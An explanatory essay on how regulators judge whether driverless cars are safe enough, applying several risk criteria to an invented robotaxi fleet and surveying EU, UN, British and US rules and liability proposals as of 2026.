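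Regulators mostly compare driverless cars with a human driver, but they have to specify what kind of driver. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered in 2022: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a standard of being safer overall than the average driver. The average includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a competent and careful driver is a stricter standard.

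### One fleet, judged by each criterion

This example uses invented numbers. A company runs 5,000 robotaxis in a city of two million people. They drive 200 million miles a year at an average of 20 mph, or 10 million hours. The rates are in deaths per billion miles:

| Driver | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Human taxi driver | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
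| Careful and competent human | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Robotaxi | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The robotaxis kill one person a year, where average drivers would kill two. The people most at risk are the 10,000 who work on foot in the busiest streets. The robotaxis kill one of them every five years, so each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed by one each year.

| Criterion | Limit | Fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
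| Aviation's fixed rate | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Fails |
| ALARP, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 | Passes, but must improve where practicable |
| As good as the existing taxis | 8 per billion miles | 5 | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 | Fails |
| Positive risk balance, or safer than average | Below 10 per billion miles | 5 | Passes |
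| Careful and competent driver | 4 per billion miles | 5 | Fails |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | None stated | – | Depends on the judge |

Some of these results depend on how the assessor applies the criterion. Aviation's limit applies to each failure condition, so an airliner with 100 such conditions has a total allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which the fleet would just meet. The fleet passes the French test when compared with human taxis, but it would fail if a rival already ran robotaxis with three deaths per billion miles. Human drivers would also fail the German mortality test, because over the same distance they would expose each street worker to a risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year.

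Under ALARP, the company must consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. Suppose a better sensor would cost $5 million a year for the whole fleet and prevent 0.3 pedestrian deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the benefit is $3 million a year. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost 1.7 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. British regulators have discussed thresholds of about 2 to 10 times the benefit. The sensor would reduce the total rate to 3.5 deaths per billion miles, so the fleet would also be safer than a careful and competent driver.

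### Deploying early or waiting for proof

A positive risk balance can justify deployment as soon as self-driving cars are slightly safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than average drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They modelled many possible futures, varying how quickly the cars spread and improved. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The cars prevented some deaths in the years when a stricter rule would have kept them off the road, and they improved sooner because developers learned from the additional driving.

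A 10 percent improvement in safety is too small to confirm in any reasonable time. A fleet would have to drive about 60 billion miles to distinguish nine deaths per billion miles from ten, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, that would take 300 years. Confirming a 90 percent improvement would take only about half a billion miles, or two and a half years at the same pace. A rule that permits small improvements therefore relies much more on the developer's judgement than one that requires large ones.

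Supporters of early deployment can reply that injuries are far more common than deaths, so injury counts would reveal a dangerous fleet sooner. This works for faults that cause many minor crashes, but not for a rare fault that usually kills.

The number of lives lost by waiting also depends on the size of the fleet. If the 5,000 robotaxis were only 10 percent safer than average drivers, they would prevent one death every five years, so a two-year delay would directly lead to less than one additional death. RAND's large totals come from mass adoption decades later, and they depend on how much an early delay would slow the cars' improvement.

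An early crash might also set the technology back. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. California also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, so the case is weak evidence that the public would turn against a company that reported such a crash openly.

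The British government uses a version of the early-deployment argument. *Automated vehicles* rejects a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, partly because it would probably delay the cars and their benefits. This position is more cautious than RAND's 10 percent, since the proposed standard is well above the average driver.

### Averages and the people harmed

The robotaxis in this invented example halve total deaths but kill a third more pedestrians and cyclists than average drivers do. Each year they prevent 1.2 deaths among people in vehicles and cause 0.2 more among pedestrians and cyclists. A defender could argue that rejecting the fleet would sacrifice six people in vehicles to save one pedestrian or cyclist.

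Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that net risk alone is an inadequate test. They accept that driverless cars should reduce total harm, but they would also ask whether the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive negligently, or fail to follow the industry's own safety standards. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to 20 years without an accident. On this view, a company whose cars pass stopped school buses must fix the fault even if its cars injure far fewer people overall.

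People who put total harm first can reply that such conditions could keep a life-saving fleet off the road. That objection holds only if the company has no practical way to protect the people who are worse off. In the example, the company could add the sensor, which would lower the rate for pedestrians and cyclists from 4 to 2.5 deaths per billion miles, below the rate of 3 for human drivers. A regulator could approve the fleet on condition that the company installs the sensor.

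The British draft takes this side of the argument, with a principle that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It does not define "disproportionate", and regulators would be very slow to detect a breach from death counts. They would need about 20 billion miles of driving to establish that the robotaxis kill four pedestrians and cyclists per billion miles rather than three, with the same confidence and chance of success as before. For a smaller group, such as children, it would take longer still. Regulators would have to rely on injuries, near misses and tests of how the cars behave around these people.

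### What the public expects of machines

In surveys, people expect self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked people in China what level of risk they would accept from each, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands among Americans. They attribute this partly to most people considering themselves better than average drivers, so that a car slightly safer than the average driver seems more dangerous to them than driving themselves.

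Herbert Diess, a car executive, predicted that people would find even a tenth of Germany's present road deaths too many. The surveys suggest that people are less demanding than that, but few respondents had ever ridden in a self-driving car, and opinions may change with experience.

*Automated vehicles* describes more detailed research, in which members of the public discussed the safety standard at six workshops in three places. They gave moderate support to the careful and competent driver as a benchmark, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was a stricter standard than the average driver. They described a careful and competent driver in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than accident rates. In an earlier government consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported this standard and 39 percent opposed it.

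Regulators may have reason not to follow these preferences. If people avoid a safer car because they overestimate their own driving, a strict standard that reflects this mistake will lead to more deaths. But there are good reasons for some of the preferences. People commonly accept more danger from activities they choose than from those that others impose on them, and a pedestrian has no say in whether a robotaxi company operates on her street. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the European Commission's research centre, allows manufacturers to consider the public's low tolerance of automated crashes when they set their safety targets. It adds that making the targets stricter over time may be good practice.

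### How uncertainty should count

The example has so far assumed that the robotaxis' death rate is known. Suppose instead that the company has driven 200 million miles with one death. The best estimate is still five deaths per billion miles, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 24. Average human drivers would have a 41 percent chance of having at most one death over that distance. A regulator who acts on the best estimate would approve the fleet, while one who requires 95 percent confidence would reject it, although both apply a positive risk balance.

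The case for using the best estimate is that refusing to allow robotaxis also leads to deaths, in crashes they would have avoided. The case for using the upper bound instead is that the company should carry the burden of proof, because it creates the new risk, profits from it and controls most of the evidence.

A known death rate and an uncertain one can have the same average but very different consequences. Suppose a second fleet has a 90 percent chance of causing two deaths per billion miles and a 10 percent chance of causing 32. Its expected rate is also five (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32). At the higher rate, it would cause an average of about 6.4 deaths in its first year, compared with 0.4 at the lower rate. A rule that stops the fleet after three deaths in that year would stop it about 95 percent of the time at the higher rate and less than 1 percent of the time at the lower rate.

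Over ten years, human drivers would kill 20 people and the first fleet would kill 10. The second fleet, with the stopping rule, would lead to about six expected deaths, including those that human drivers cause after replacing a dangerous fleet. Uncertainty can therefore be worth accepting if the operator can discover a mistake quickly and reverse it. Nolte and colleagues consider the ability to ground a fleet part of a good safety culture.

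By this calculation, people would have to die before the regulator could tell that the second fleet was dangerous. Starting with a tenth of the cars would not help much if the regulator counted only deaths, because it would still wait for three, which would take about ten times as long to occur. A small trial reduces deaths only if the operator also acts on injuries, near misses and traffic violations, which give earlier warning.

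### What the law requires in late 2026

#### European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area, on a fixed route between two points, or while parking. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. This is close to the French railway principle, because a risk equal to that of a manually driven vehicle is acceptable.

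The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria. A note in the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which the invented fleet would just meet. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example, and suggest that a figure for the particular service and operational design domain (ODD) may be more suitable. The example figure comes from accident data on ordinary buses, coaches, trucks and cars. It does not reflect how well careful drivers perform, although the regulation calls for manufacturers to consider data on careful drivers where it exists.

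According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a separate limit allows EU countries together to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year under the scheme for driverless vehicles. The company in the example would need until the fourth year to register its 5,000 cars. The 2026 regulation makes unlimited numbers possible only for automated parking, where it sets a stricter test. At no more than 30 km/h, the system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path or crossing it. This requirement is realistic in a car park because a slow car can stop within a few metres.

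*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) criticises the EU's approach for moving testing onto public roads. Eriksson argues that regulators cannot fully inspect these systems in a laboratory, so they test the behaviour of the whole vehicle and keep monitoring it after approval. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment that never formally ends. Defenders can reply that no laboratory could reproduce everything that happens on a road, and that the limit on registrations keeps the experiment small. Neither reply addresses the objection that other road users were never asked to take part.

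#### United Nations

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions, one for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and one that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

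According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also record safety data and report on performance after deployment. The rules were expected to take effect about a month after the article appeared, whereas the British consultation gives early 2027 for the regulation that Britain would use.

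The UN rules leave "competent and careful" open to interpretation. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could use either a model of a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard by different tests. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

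#### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with them than without them. The government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles in June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September. The draft uses the careful and competent driver as its standard and describes that standard through ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic laws, respond to hazards early, interact safely with emergency services and operate only within their design limits.

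*Automated vehicles* gives reasons for not setting a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, accident rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. Officials will therefore assess the vehicles' behaviour before deployment, and the Secretary of State for Transport will report on their safety every year.

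This approach assumes that a car which behaves like a careful driver in tests will also have a careful driver's accident rate. That is plausible for a person, whose skill in one situation is a good guide to their skill in another. It is less certain for a learned component, which can drive smoothly for months and then fail to recognise an unusual pedestrian. The draft also leaves out explainability as a principle, because the government thinks other parts of the law can deal with it better. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence.

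#### United States

The United States still has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. Developers follow rules that vary by state, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that NHTSA plans to change this by identifying "behavioral competencies" and creating objective tests for them (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, republished in Claims Journal, 2026). He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends.

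Objective tests are easier to enforce than a phrase such as "careful and competent", but developers can prepare for a fixed set of tests without making their cars drive equally well in situations the tests don't cover. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal. In October it proposed equipment specifications for vehicles that only an automated system can drive (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). The equipment rules may therefore arrive before any federal test of driving ability.

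### Who decides and who bears the risk

| Place | Who sets the criteria | Who allows the vehicles on the road |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The manufacturer, within the regulation | A national authority approves the type, and member states control its use |
| Great Britain | The Secretary of State, through the safety principles | The Secretary of State |
| United States | Mostly the manufacturer, until NHTSA finishes its rules | Individual states, some of which require permits |

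In all three places, the manufacturer produces most of the evidence. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that an EU authority that approves a system accepts its residual risk, while the manufacturer remains responsible for its safety throughout its life. People who live where the cars operate have little direct influence on either decision. In ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), road safety campaigners make a similar complaint about driver assistance, objecting that an EU committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities based on one country's approval.

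Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and benefit from the trip. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers face part of the risk without choosing to, although they may also benefit if the cars replace more dangerous drivers. When someone dies, courts have to decide who is to blame.

German law has traditionally dealt with residual risk through the doctrine of permitted risk. Society allows driving because it values the benefits, although it knows that some people will die. A driver who takes proper care is not at fault for the danger that remains. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Keiichi Ito argues that this arrangement has always been lopsided, because everyone benefits from traffic while individual drivers take almost all the blame for accidents, and that it becomes untenable when no driver's judgement contributes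 to the crash.

Ito proposes making the public authorities that approve and supervise the vehicles liable for crashes, with manufacturers paying into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear accidents. Victims would not have to prove which line of code or training image caused a crash, and officials would have a reason to examine the evidence carefully before approving a fleet. But a shared fund could weaken a manufacturer's incentive to improve its own cars, because its competitors would pay part of the cost of its crashes. Basing each company's contribution on its safety record would reduce this problem, but a new company has no record, so its first payments would have to depend on the same uncertain estimates as its approval.
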